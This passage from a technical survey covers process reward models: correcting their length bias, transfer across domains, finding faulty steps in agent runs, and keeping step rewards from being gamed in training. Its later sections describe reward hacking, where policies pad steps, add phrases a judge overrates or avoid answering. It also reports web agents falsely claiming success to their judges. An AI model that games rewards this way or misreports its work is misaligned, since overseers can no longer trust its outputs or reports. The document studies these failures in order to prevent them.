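corrected score = σ(b) · (r − c) − α · ℓ

σ(b) lies between 0 and 1, and α is very small. The constant c is usually about 1.1, so r − c is negative, and a larger σ(b) lowers the corrected score. Suppose a PRM gives a short step 0.90 and a wordier version of it 0.93, and σ(b) is 0.5 for the short version and 0.8 for the wordy one. Ignoring the last term, the corrected scores are 0.5 · (0.90 − 1.1) = −0.10 and 0.8 · (0.93 − 1.1) = −0.14, so the short version now ranks higher.

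The table shows the effect on a PRM trained on PRM800K when it chose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B. Length is the average number of tokens in the chosen solution.

| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 44.8 | 49.2 | 556 | 313 |
| GSM-Plus (school problems) | 71.0 | 73.8 | 325 | 203 |

With solutions from two weaker policies, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.9 points. These tests exaggerate the problem, because eight of the 16 solutions were artificially lengthened copies of the other eight. In ordinary use, solutions also differ in length for good reasons. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers set α too high, probably because the correction then rejected solutions that had to be long.

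Zheng and colleagues also applied the correction to VersaPRM in computer science, economics, chemistry, biology, philosophy and a mixed category. Accuracy rose and the chosen solutions became shorter in these subjects too, so training on many subjects had not removed VersaPRM's bias toward longer solutions.

### Planning puzzles and tool calls

Tests published in 2026 have extended the question to planning and agents. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, made training data from puzzles that a program can solve exactly. In one of them, Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The program compares each possible move with the best solution and assigns one of five labels:

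- 0 for a move that the rules forbid
- 0.25 for a move that makes the goal unreachable, such as pushing a box into a corner
- 0.5 for a move after which the player has to return to an earlier position
- 0.75 for a valid move that isn't part of any shortest solution
- 1 for a move that is part of a shortest solution

Pisano and Navigli generated nearly a million labelled moves from 14,714 problems and translated them into ordinary language. Adding these moves to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved the resulting PRMs in mathematics, and improved them even more on other kinds of reasoning. Labels from one field can therefore help in another, as Chen and colleagues also found. Pisano and Navigli also cite a 2026 study by Molfese and colleagues in which leading PRMs did poorly on commonsense reasoning.

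Results for agents are less encouraging. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 decisions by agents that call tools such as databases and messaging services. At each decision, a judge must choose between a right action and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. PRMs for mathematics and web navigation did poorly, with many scoring around 55% or lower. PRMs with only 4 billion parameters did much better after training on tool use, though their training data included other decisions from two of the benchmark's four sources.

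Li and colleagues conclude that skill at judging mathematics does not transfer directly to tool use. But many open general-purpose models also scored no higher than 55%, so the low scores may be due as much to the task's difficulty as to the mathematical training. The best mathematics PRM also missed most errors in medical steps.

### Why programming might be different

One explanation is that programming resembles mathematics. A competition program and a competition proof both need exact definitions and a chain of deductions in which one slip can ruin the result. Zeng and colleagues' results partly fit this idea, because the mathematics PRMs helped more in physics and chemistry than in philosophy. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM added only 0.33 points in computer science, less than in business. Computer science exam questions may depend more on factual knowledge than programming does. Nobody has measured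 how close each subject is to mathematics and used that to predict a PRM's gain, so this is still a conjecture.

The judges also started from very different models. Chen and colleagues used a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, while the mathematics PRMs in the VersaPRM study had 7 or 8 billion, and some came from models specialised in mathematics. Zeng and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the starting model matters. Their version of VersaPRM trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse than the one trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and they attribute this to the Qwen model's weak general knowledge.

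Their results for two PRMs trained on PRM800K support the same conclusion. In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, the PRM based on Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.86 points and the one based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 0.40, although the Qwen-based PRM was better in mathematics. The 0.46-point difference is only about six questions in 1,309. Lightman and colleagues' GPT-4-based mathematics judge also beat majority voting on exams that included physics and chemistry.

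No one has tested whether a larger judge transfers better. Chen and colleagues compared judges with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but only on mathematics. Size alone is not enough, because in Qiu and colleagues' test on data analysis, which also involves writing code, a mathematics PRM with 72 billion parameters did much worse than majority voting. That PRM was based on a model specialised in mathematics, so a large general-purpose judge might have done better.

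Chen and colleagues also did not report how well Qwen2.5-72B would have judged the programs without any step training. The model is far larger than the policies and may already be able to detect many of their mistakes. If so, that ability could account for most of the improvement, which would also explain why mathematics and code labels produced such similar judges.

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that the PRM prefers answers with similar underlying patterns in both fields. To look for such patterns, they fed answers to a reference model and calculated how strongly each of its weights was involved in processing them:

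involvement of a weight = |weight × gradient|

The gradient measures how much a small change in a weight would change the model's output. Two answers count as similar if they involve the same weights to a similar degree. Randomly sampled mathematics and code answers had a similarity of 26.75, which rose to 30.95 when the mathematics PRM chose the answers in both fields. The researchers also show a correct solution in which the passages where the model reconsiders its work got higher scores.

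This evidence is weak. Correct answers may resemble one another more than incorrect ones do, so any good judge might raise the similarity. The experiment needed a comparison with correct answers chosen at random. The example of visible rethinking is a single case, and rethinking may deserve a high score if it corrects an error. Zheng and colleagues' evidence on length is stronger because they changed a step's length while trying to keep its meaning fixed. It shows that PRMs are biased toward length, but not that this bias helped the mathematics PRM choose programs.

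### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by building judges from models with 8 and 72 billion parameters in the same general-purpose family. At each size, they would train one judge on mathematics steps and another on the same number of code steps, labeled using tests, and give a third no step training. All the judges would use the same rule to choose among the same solutions to programming problems and to law and history questions. The researchers would then have the judges choose again after rewriting the solutions to equal length and removing phrases such as "wait, let me check", without changing the reasoning.

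| If the main cause is | the mathematics judge should |
|---|---|
| the closeness of code to mathematics | help with code at both sizes, but not with law or history at either |
| the starting model's knowledge | do better in all three fields at 72 billion parameters, but hardly beat the judge without step training |
| a preference for surface patterns | lose much of its advantage after the rewriting |

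More than one of these results could appear at once. The law and history part would take relatively little work, because Zeng and colleagues have released their questions, solutions and labels.

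## Whether models can find the faulty step in a long agent run

Many step labels for agents come from a model that read the run and marked where it went wrong. DataPRM learned from such labels, and Zheng and colleagues describe GUI-Shepherd, a judge for agents that operate screens, whose labels come partly from people and partly from a GPT model. If models can't find the faulty step, these labels are mostly noise, and developers would do better to train on final results, as advocates of whole-answer judging recommend. Rollout labels and labels from running code are less affected because they depend on what happens after the step, not on a reader's opinion.

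Finding a fault afterwards is also a different task from choosing the next action. A judge choosing the next action might compare five proposed clicks on the current page, whereas one looking for a fault has to pick out a single step from a run that may have more than a hundred steps, most of which look reasonable.

### Agent runs that people annotated

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects runs in which teams of agents failed to answer questions about the real world. Software assembled the teams for 126 of these runs, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a team that people designed. The resulting dataset, Who&When, marks one agent and one step as responsible for each failure. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues at Patronus AI, 2025) marks every error in a run and its type. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) presents TrajErrBench, which marks one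 critical step in each failed run and includes much longer runs.

| Dataset | Runs | Steps per run | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | 126 | 5 to 10 | Three experts, unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, discussed them until they agreed |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 5 to 130 | As above |
| TRAIL | 148 | 8.3 on average for research questions, 32.6 for software | Four annotators; reviewers changed 5.3% and 5.6% of steps |
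| TrajErrBench, tool use | 400 | 29.3 on average | κ = 0.91 |
| TrajErrBench, software | 86 | 119.7 on average | κ = 0.67 |

The κ here is Fleiss' κ, which is like Cohen's κ but allows more than two annotators. Its fall from 0.91 to 0.67 suggests that people also find long software runs harder, though the two sets differ in subject as well as length.

The TRAIL figures look better than they are, because the reviewers started from existing labels and only about 19% of the steps in the software runs contained an error. Changing 5.6% of the steps could therefore mean changing a considerable share of the error labels.

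Annotating runs by hand is slow. The three Who&When annotators spent 84 hours on 184 runs, about 27 minutes per run, partly because they had to visit the websites an agent had read to see whether it had missed something. TRAIL's annotation took nearly two hours per run, including several rounds of checking, even though its annotators looked up nothing outside the record.

### A run with two defensible answers

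Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. Ana Ortiz from Bristol writes that her kettle is broken and asks for her money back. The agent takes ten steps:

1. It reads the request.
2. It searches the customer list for "Ortez" and finds nobody.
3. It searches for "Ortiz" and finds two customers called Ana, one in Leeds and one in Bristol.
4. It opens the Leeds account.
5. It finds a kettle among the orders.
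6. It looks up the refund rules, which allow 30 days.
7. It confirms that the order is less than 30 days old.
8. It opens the delivery record, which shows an address in Leeds, and carries on.
9. It pays back £40.
10. It tells the customer in Bristol that her money is on its way.

The first error is the misspelling in step 2, but it did no harm. One annotator could blame step 4, where the agent opened the Leeds account, because every later step would have been fine with the right account. Another could blame step 8, because the agent could still have corrected its guess but ignored evidence that the account was wrong. The first answer suggests that the agent should ask for more details when two customers match, and the second that it should compare the record with the request before it pays.

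No step produces an error message, and the damage appears only after the payment. A judge therefore has to connect the address in step 8 with a detail from the original request. In a run of 120 steps, thousands of lines could separate the two.

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error with a thought experiment:

Δ(t) = 1 if the run failed but would succeed with the mistake in step t corrected, and 0 otherwise

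decisive error = the earliest t for which Δ(t) = 1

The steps before t stay the same, and the later ones are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, the misspelling is the decisive error under this definition, because if someone corrects step 2 and every later step is also right, Ana gets her refund. The first mistake in any run meets the definition as long as the task is possible, so the definition can't separate the first error from the decisive one. The annotators were told to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then one of its steps, which is closer to ordinary judgement.

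Later definitions avoid the misspelling but still leave room for disagreement. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the failure, so someone has to decide which error that was. *TRAJDEBUG* looks for the error that best explains the failure. Wasting part of the budget early on is to blame for a later mistake only if it plausibly kept the agent from avoiding that mistake.

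A step scorer can also serve as a fault finder. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) does this by picking the step with the lowest reward. If the reward measures progress, that is the step at which the chance of success falls most, and this depends on the agent. Here are invented chances that the right customer gets her money, for two agents that took the same ten steps:

| After step | Agent that rarely checks addresses | Agent that usually checks them |
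|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The biggest drop comes at step 4 for the first agent and at step 8 for the second, which would normally have detected the wrong address, so both annotators could be right, each about a different agent.

A simpler remedy, used in *RecordRoute* (2026), is to count a predicted step as correct if it is in a set of accepted steps, which in this run could be steps 4 and 8.

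### How often models found the step

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read one step at a time until it saw an error, or repeatedly decided which half of the record contained the error. In some tests, it also received the right answer to the question the agents had failed to answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it named the same step as the annotators.

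| Method | Short runs, with answer | Short runs, without | Magentic-One, with answer | Magentic-One, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Whole record | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Halving | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The 14.2% in the paper's abstract is the average of the four step-by-step scores. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

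GPT-4o may have done slightly better compared with chance than the table suggests. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested random guessing on the 126 short runs and found it was right only 11.9% of the time. By that standard, GPT-4o was at or above chance with every method.

The model was much better at naming the responsible agent than at finding the faulty step. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average when it read the whole record. When it read the whole record of a Magentic-One run, it came within five steps of the marked step 43.1% of the time. That could save a developer some reading, but a training label that is five steps off rewards or penalises the wrong action.

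The best model in TRAIL, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), scored 54.6% for locating errors in research runs and 23.8% in software runs. When it also had to name the type of error, the scores fell to 18.3% and 5.0%. These scores aren't comparable with those for Who&When, because a run in TRAIL has nearly six errors on average, many of them minor formatting faults that didn't cause a failure.

Length was a problem here too. The software runs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models, including OpenAI's o3, could not process records that long. Across the dataset, models located errors less accurately in longer records (the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.38).

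All these scores come from models from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. There are signs of progress, such as Fan and colleagues' small judge from 2026, which found the first error in about half of the agent runs it checked. Zhao and colleagues compared many methods on the 126 short runs of Who&When and report accuracies from 4.8% to 45.2%. One of those methods is a ranker trained on features of the execution, so the top score may not come from a language model.

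### When the judge believes the agent

In the tests on Who&When, the judge is told that the run failed, but often nobody knows whether a run has failed. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts judge 1,302 complete runs by web agents, without marking individual steps. Two experts agreed on whether the run succeeded in 89.3% of the runs that both had judged, all by a GPT-4o agent on WebArena's simulated websites. The most precise of the 12 language-model judges used GPT-4o, and 69.8% of the runs it labeled successful had succeeded.

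Some of the judge's errors came from trusting the agent's own account. In one run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and approved the run. In another, a user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. A judge that looks for the faulty step reads the same kind of record, so it could miss the mistake for the same reason.

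Side effects, such as unwanted purchases, were even harder to judge. When GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time. In the refund example, a judge would have to notice that a stranger in Leeds had received £40.

Fixed rules can lead to the opposite mistake, rejecting runs that succeeded. The benchmarks' checking programs passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One program, for example, would reject a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the name. A judge asked to explain why such a run failed would have to find an error that doesn't exist.

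### Ways to make the search easier

In Zhang and colleagues' table, the judge scored lower when given the right answer in two of the six comparisons, although they write that the answer raised accuracy in every case. The answer clearly helped when GPT-4o read short runs step by step or by halves. On the Magentic-One runs, the scores differed by at most one run. The right answer can reveal that the agents went wrong without showing at which step.

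Repeatedly halving the sequence of steps to find the error works well in mathematics, where rollouts test each half. In agent runs, a model only judges which half contains the error, and it can't go back after a wrong choice. A run of 64 steps takes six choices, so if each is right 80% of the time, the search ends at the right step only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Reading step by step has a similar weakness because one false alarm ends the search, and the chance of a false alarm grows with every step read, as it does for a process reward model.

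GPT-4o did better when it combined two methods, first reading the whole Magentic-One record to name the responsible agent, then going through that agent's actions one at a time. It found the marked step in 12.3% of the runs, compared with 7.9% when it only read step by step, but it used 149,000 tokens per run instead of 88,000.

More reasoning also helped some models. OpenAI's o1 found the faulty step in 13.8% of the Magentic-One runs when it read step by step, though DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, found it in only 6.9%. On TRAIL's research runs, o3's score for locating errors rose from 33.1% at its lowest reasoning setting to 53.5% at its highest.

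Training a special judge requires labelled failures. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* reports that one such judge, AgenTracer, learned from about 2,500. Planting errors in good runs is an easy way to get labels, but the edits can leave traces. Zhao and colleagues altered records of software runs so that a step relied on an outdated version of a file or lost a connection it needed. A simple check for traces of editing found every planted fault, so they refused to count these runs as evidence about judges. The errors inserted into medical solutions for MedPRMBench raise a similar concern.

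For ToolPRMBench, Li and colleagues had a model read a failed run alongside a reference solution, identify the first wrong step and propose a correction. Three other models, including GPT-5, then voted on whether the correction was better than the original action, and people agreed with the result in 96 of 100 checked cases. But this vote can't show that the step caused the failure. Replacing "Ortez" with "Ortiz" would pass because it is an improvement, even if the misspelling didn't cause the run to fail.

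A more direct method is to change the suspected step and run the rest again. Nechnech and colleagues did this with programs, swapping in correct functions to check their labels. The labels in Who&When use the same idea, but the annotators only imagined the corrected run. Replaying an agent's run requires an environment that can be reset, as rollouts do.

### Whether better judges led to better agents

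The clearest evidence comes from judge models that choose an agent's next action. On WebRewardBench, GPT-4o-mini without a checklist ranked actions worse than chance, and the web agent completed fewer tasks with it as the judge than with no judge. Web-Shepherd ranked actions far better and helped the same agent complete more tasks. WebArbiter beat Web-Shepherd on a second benchmark and probably helped agents more too, though the agents seem to have been tested on different sets of tasks.

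Better judging went with better agents here, at least when the difference in accuracy was large. The relationship can fail to hold when the difference is smaller or when the tests measure something else. In medicine, a judge trained to find faulty steps mostly did worse than a majority vote at picking the best answer.

Zhang et al. and Deshpande et al. compared their judges' findings on finished runs with human labels, but did not use those findings to repair an agent. Zhang et al.'s results suggest that inaccurate judges could still be useful. Over all the Magentic-One runs, each of their three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer could act on that overall result without trusting any single verdict, whereas a training method that penalises individual steps has to use every verdict, including any that are wrong.

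### A test with replays

An experiment could measure both abilities on the same runs. Researchers would collect a few hundred failed runs by current agents in resettable environments and have people confirm that each run failed. For each run, several annotators would independently list every step they would accept as the cause of the failure, and the judges would then name the step they consider the cause.

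For each step that a person or a judge named, the researchers would restore the state just before it, put in a corrected action and let the same agent finish 20 times. They would also let it finish 20 times from the same state without the correction, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt by luck. In the refund example, correcting step 2 would change nothing, but correcting either step 4 or step 8 should help.

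The researchers would then train copies of the agent, penalizing steps chosen by the judges, the annotators, the replays or at random, and train one more copy on final results alone. If the judges' choices produced an agent no better than random choices did, their labels would be worthless for training, even if their explanations were plausible. If the judges' choices worked as well as the annotators', disagreements over steps 4 and 8 would matter little. If even the annotators' choices did not beat training on final results, matching human labels would be the wrong goal for these judges.

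## Whether step rewards can be used in training without being gamed

A judge that only chooses among finished answers can be wrong without making the model worse. Suppose a judge overrates any answer containing the words "I have double-checked this", and a model writes them in 1% of its answers. Among 16 answers to a question, at least one contains the words about 15% of the time, so the flaw can affect at most about 15% of the judge's choices, and that limit stays the same from one question to the next. If the same judge supplies the reward in training, however, the model can learn to exploit the flaw, which is called reward gaming or reward hacking. Answers with those words get too much reward, so the model writes them more often until nearly every answer contains them.

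A policy can also game step rewards by taking more steps, because it controls how many it takes. Suppose a search agent earns 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for every action that a judge considers useful, with a limit of 100 actions. Answering after five useful actions earns 1.5, while reading relevant pages until the limit earns 10. The agent therefore learns never to answer. Policies that write code can exploit per-line rewards in the same way by writing extra lines and comments.

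### Rewards that cancel out around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a general remedy for this problem long before language models, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

step reward = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and it is 1 when there is no discounting. The advantages in the example of the shop's returns policy are rewards of this kind, with the chance of success as the potential. Opening "Delivery" gave a reward of −0.2 and pressing "back" gave +0.2, so the loop adds up to zero however often the agent repeats it. On any longer route, the potentials in between also cancel, so the total reward is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start.

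Ng and colleagues proved that such rewards never change which policies are best, as long as every route ends at the same potential, usually zero. Every route from a given start then receives the same extra amount, so only the task reward can make one route better than another. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward for moving between states can change which policies are best in some environments.

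*OASES* (2026) comes close to this design for search agents. It rewards each search for how much it improves the model's ability to answer the original question, scored the same way as the final answer. A search that doesn't improve this ability earns no reward. The rewards add up to the ability after the last search minus the ability before the first. Because the end point isn't fixed at zero, an agent that gathers good evidence still earns some reward for it even if its final answer is wrong.

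Language-model training breaks several of the theorem's conditions. The state is usually everything written so far, so an agent that presses "back" has a longer record than before, and a judge may score the longer record differently. Most systems also use the judge's score itself as the reward, instead of the change in that score. Methods such as GRPO then rescale rewards within each group of attempts, so the terms may no longer cancel. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which a real training run seldom reaches.

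Even when all the conditions hold, shaping preserves any loophole in the task reward. Without a task reward, every route from the same start earns the same total, so the agent has nothing to learn.

### Tying step scores to the answer

Developers of search agents have mostly kept step scores in line with results in other ways. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues at Alibaba and the University of California, Los Angeles, trained agents to answer factual questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A search query has no official answer, so a judge model with 8 billion parameters marked each step on criteria such as whether the query suited the question and whether the agent extracted the right facts. A step that earned four of six points received a score of 0.67.

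Their method, Principle Process Reward (PPR), combines this score p with the final result o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

step reward = p + o − 1

The final answer earns o, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one example, an agent had to name a rally co-driver. Its two searches scored 4/6 and 6/6 and its answer was right, so the searches earned 0.67 and 1 and the answer earned 1. With a wrong answer, these rewards would have been −0.33, 0 and 0. A failed run can never earn a positive reward, however high its steps score.

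The formula can still be gamed. Training adds up the rewards, so an agent that is about to answer correctly can raise its total by first making an unnecessary search that scores 0.7. An agent that is likely to fail loses reward with every imperfect search, so it does better to give up early. The limit of two or three turns per question gave the agent little opportunity to do either. Xu and colleagues found that the agent settled on a single search for simple questions, but the limit there was two turns, so this is a weak test of whether it would add unnecessary searches.

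The table shows the average percentage of questions answered correctly on seven datasets.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final results only, best of several methods | 32.7 | 38.1 |
| With step scores from Qwen3-8B | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| With step scores from Qwen3-235B | 33.9 | 34.0 |
| PPR | 37.5 | 40.0 |

General-purpose judges barely helped the smaller policy and made the larger one perform worse than it did when trained on results alone. One reason was that the judges often failed to give a score in the required format.

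The adjustment formula also mattered. On three of the datasets, the smaller policy averaged 49.1% with PPR but 38.4% when trained on the result and the raw step scores. Search-R1, which trains on results alone, averaged 42.9% on the same three datasets, so using unadjusted step rewards was worse than using no step rewards.

PPR's judge was right on only 61.3% of the examples in the paper's own benchmark, where guessing would be right about half the time. As evidence against gaming, the paper reports that step scores and answer accuracy rose together during training. This rules out the crudest failure, in which scores rise while answers get worse, but some of the rise in scores could still come from steps that the judge rates higher without their being any better.

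### A critic that has seen the answer

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, gave the judge the official answer. After each run, a critic model reads the whole record and marks every search as good (1) or bad (0). The critic itself doesn't change during training. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the credit is:

step credit = mark / number of good searches in the run

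total credit = α · step credit + (1 − α) · result credit

The result credit is the one GRPO uses, and α sets the balance between it and the step credit. Two searches that the critic rates as good get a step credit of 0.5 each, and four get 0.25 each, so the agent can't raise the total by adding more of them. Unlike PPR, this method can give positive step credit in a failed run.

A critic with access to the answer is harder to mislead. It can detect that a plausible query was about the wrong person. But access to the answer can also make its judgements unfair, because a sensible search that happened to find nothing may be marked as redundant in hindsight.

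Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used Qwen2.5 policies and critics of the same size. On four datasets whose questions require several facts, their 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 34.3%, compared with 29.6% for StepSearch, an earlier method with step rewards, and 23.9% for Search-R1. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 38.4%, 36.2% and 35.5%. Training on results alone collapsed after about 400 steps, while training with the critic kept improving. This stability is encouraging, but an agent could also learn steadily to write searches that score well with the critic without being useful.

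Xu's group tested on the same four datasets, where their 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 averaged only 31.0% and PPR averaged 31.6%. The two papers' figures for Search-R1 differ by 4.5 points, more than either method gained over Search-R1 at this size. The set-ups differed in starting model, number of searches allowed and other respects, so it would be unwise to rank the two methods by their published scores.

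SmartSearch, a 2026 method by Wen, Dong and Dou, uses process rewards to guide how an agent refines individual queries, and these rewards are also only as reliable as the scores they are based on.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, recommends treating a model's estimates of credit as proxies unless researchers have calibrated them by restoring earlier states. For a similar reason, PROVER (*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) uses a judge only to pick a part of the run that looks important. Fresh continuations in the environment then determine how much credit that part gets. An agent that fooled the judge would waste some continuations but gain no credit directly. Like rollout labels, this method needs an environment that can be reset.

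### Changing the size of a penalty

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) presents SSPO, a method that uses the policy's own predictions instead of a separate judge to decide how strongly to penalise each step of a failed run. The researchers, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei, used it to train Qwen3-8B to answer difficult questions on the live web.

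1. For each of about 6,000 training questions, a larger model collects short pieces of evidence for the right answer, about five on average.
2. After a failed run, a program calculates how likely the policy was to write each step.
3. It repeats the calculation with the evidence and the policy's wrong answer added to the prompt.
4. It multiplies the step's penalty by a weight:

weight = min(probability without evidence / probability with evidence, 1 + ε)

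If the evidence makes a step in a failed run twice as likely, the step's penalty is halved. If the evidence makes the step less likely, the penalty grows, up to a limit set by ε. Steps in successful runs are not reweighted. The final result still determines whether training makes a run more or less likely, so a step that looks good can reduce the penalty for a failure but can't turn it into a reward.

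The table gives scores in percent.

| Training | BrowseComp | GAIA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 11.7 | 44.8 | 67.2 | 41.2 |
| Then GRPO | 13.6 | 47.3 | 69.8 | 43.6 |
| Then SSPO | 15.7 | 49.3 | 73.0 | 46.0 |

The weights doubled the gain from reinforcement learning and added only about 5% to the computing time per training step.

Training the policy to imitate the same predictions had the opposite effect. In a small test, the policy needed 17.7 turns per question without the evidence but 3.5 with it. When Wu and colleagues trained it to imitate the predictions it made with the evidence, it searched less, as if it had evidence that it would lack in real use. After 50 training steps, it scored 11.8% on part of BrowseComp, compared with 12.8% for GRPO and 14.5% for SSPO. A version that weighted each token separately also scored 11.8%, so SSPO's gain depended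 on weighting whole steps.

The researchers also found that short, focused searches tended to receive smaller penalties, while long searches that repeated many words from the evidence often received larger ones. An agent therefore couldn't easily avoid penalties by copying key terms from the question. This analysis tests for one obvious trick, but a policy might find others in a longer training run.

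### Rewarding reasoning only when the program works

Gaming is easiest to see when researchers remove a safeguard on purpose, as Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did. Their method, which they called Posterior-GRPO in an earlier version of the paper, trains a policy to write its reasoning and then a program. A reward model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1, but the score counts only if the program passes all its tests:

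reward = format + result + (reasoning score if result = 1, otherwise 0)

The format and the result each receive a score of 0 or 1. The reward model was trained on pairs of explanations that another model had written and then either improved or deliberately damaged, for example by adding a factual error.

When the reasoning score counted for every program, it rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps, but the programs stopped improving. With the condition in place, the score rose slowly and the programs kept improving. A softer rule, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict condition.

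The reward values help explain this. Suppose a policy fails a hard problem and its reasoning scores 0.1. If the reasoning score is simply added to the reward for a correct answer, solving the problem would add 1 to the total, but more impressive reasoning could add almost as much and is probably much easier to learn. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), which uses process rewards for web components and mathematics, recommends that rewards be bounded, correlate with success and let the overall score dominate. Simple addition keeps the reward bounded but doesn't let the result dominate.

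| Policy | Before training | Results only | With reasoning rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, average of code tests | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of three mathematics tests | 24.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 |

Training with step rewards, rather than on results alone, raised Qwen2.5-Coder's LiveCodeBench score from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems but left it at 9.7% on hard ones. The score on MATH500 didn't change, and the gain on the 2024 AIME, a math competition with 30 problems, amounts to two problems.

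The judge was weak, picking the better explanation in 62.6% of 219 pairs that people had checked, where guessing would achieve 50%. The condition protects the policy from the judge's mistakes on faulty programs but not on correct ones, where the policy can still increase its reward by writing whatever kind of reasoning the judge scores highly. The policy didn't learn to pad its answers, since its LiveCodeBench responses were 23.4% shorter on average than with training on results alone.

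### A score from inside the model

In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) score the policy's internal computation instead of its text. A small network with 46 million parameters takes as input the policy's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, along with the policy's other internal values. The network learns to score correct attempts higher than incorrect ones, and to score an attempt lower when the researchers scramble its attention weights.

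The researchers, at Zhejiang University and Huawei, call this an attention process reward model, although it gives a single score to a whole attempt. They use the score as follows:

credit = ordinary credit + β · (score − average score of the group)

β was between 0.1 and 0.3 in the main experiments. The extra term applies only if some attempts in the group succeed and others fail, and the researchers regularly retrain the network on new attempts whose results they have checked.

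The method was tested on mathematics and code with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Average accuracy was higher than with DAPO, a training method related to GRPO, by 1.34 points in mathematics (57.8% against 56.5%) and 1.64 points in code (39.4% against 37.8%). Accuracy was higher on three of the four mathematics test sets and 2.5 points lower on the fourth. The network ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 91.9% of the time in mathematics and 75.6% of the time in code.

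Han and colleagues checked that the scores reflect more than length. Among correct mathematical solutions, the scores correlated at about 0.4 with a language model's ratings of the reasoning and almost not at all with length. They did not test whether training teaches the policy to produce attention patterns that score well without better reasoning. It could, because training changes the weights that produce attention. Regular retraining on checked results may limit the problem, since a pattern that also appears in wrong attempts should lose its value.

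### When every attempt fails

Most of these methods are safest on problems the policy sometimes solves. The table shows what besides points for format can still guide training when all attempts at a problem have the same result.

| Method | All attempts fail | All attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| PPR (Xu and colleagues) | Step scores, none above zero | Step scores, none below zero |
| CriticSearch (Zhang and colleagues) | The critic's marks | The critic's marks |
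| SSPO (Wu and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reasoning rewards (Fan and colleagues) | Nothing | Reasoning scores |
| Attention scores (Han and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing |

Dai's group wanted step rewards for code because a policy learns nothing from results when all its attempts fail. The strictest safeguards against gaming give up this benefit. *ARBOR* keeps it for search agents by using rubric scores even when all results are equal. Only those scores can then tell the attempts apart, but nothing corrects them if the rubric is wrong.

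All of these attempts need a known right answer. Without one, PPR's formula lacks o, the critic has no answer to consult, and Fan's condition has no test to apply. *PRPO* (2026) argues that even perfectly estimated step scores are unsafe on their own if training compares them with an average. Suppose the three steps of a correct solution score 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Their average is 0.87, so the first step gets a credit of −0.17, and training makes that correct step less likely. *PRPO* attributes the collapse of models trained only on step scores to such fluctuations, especially to very low scores.

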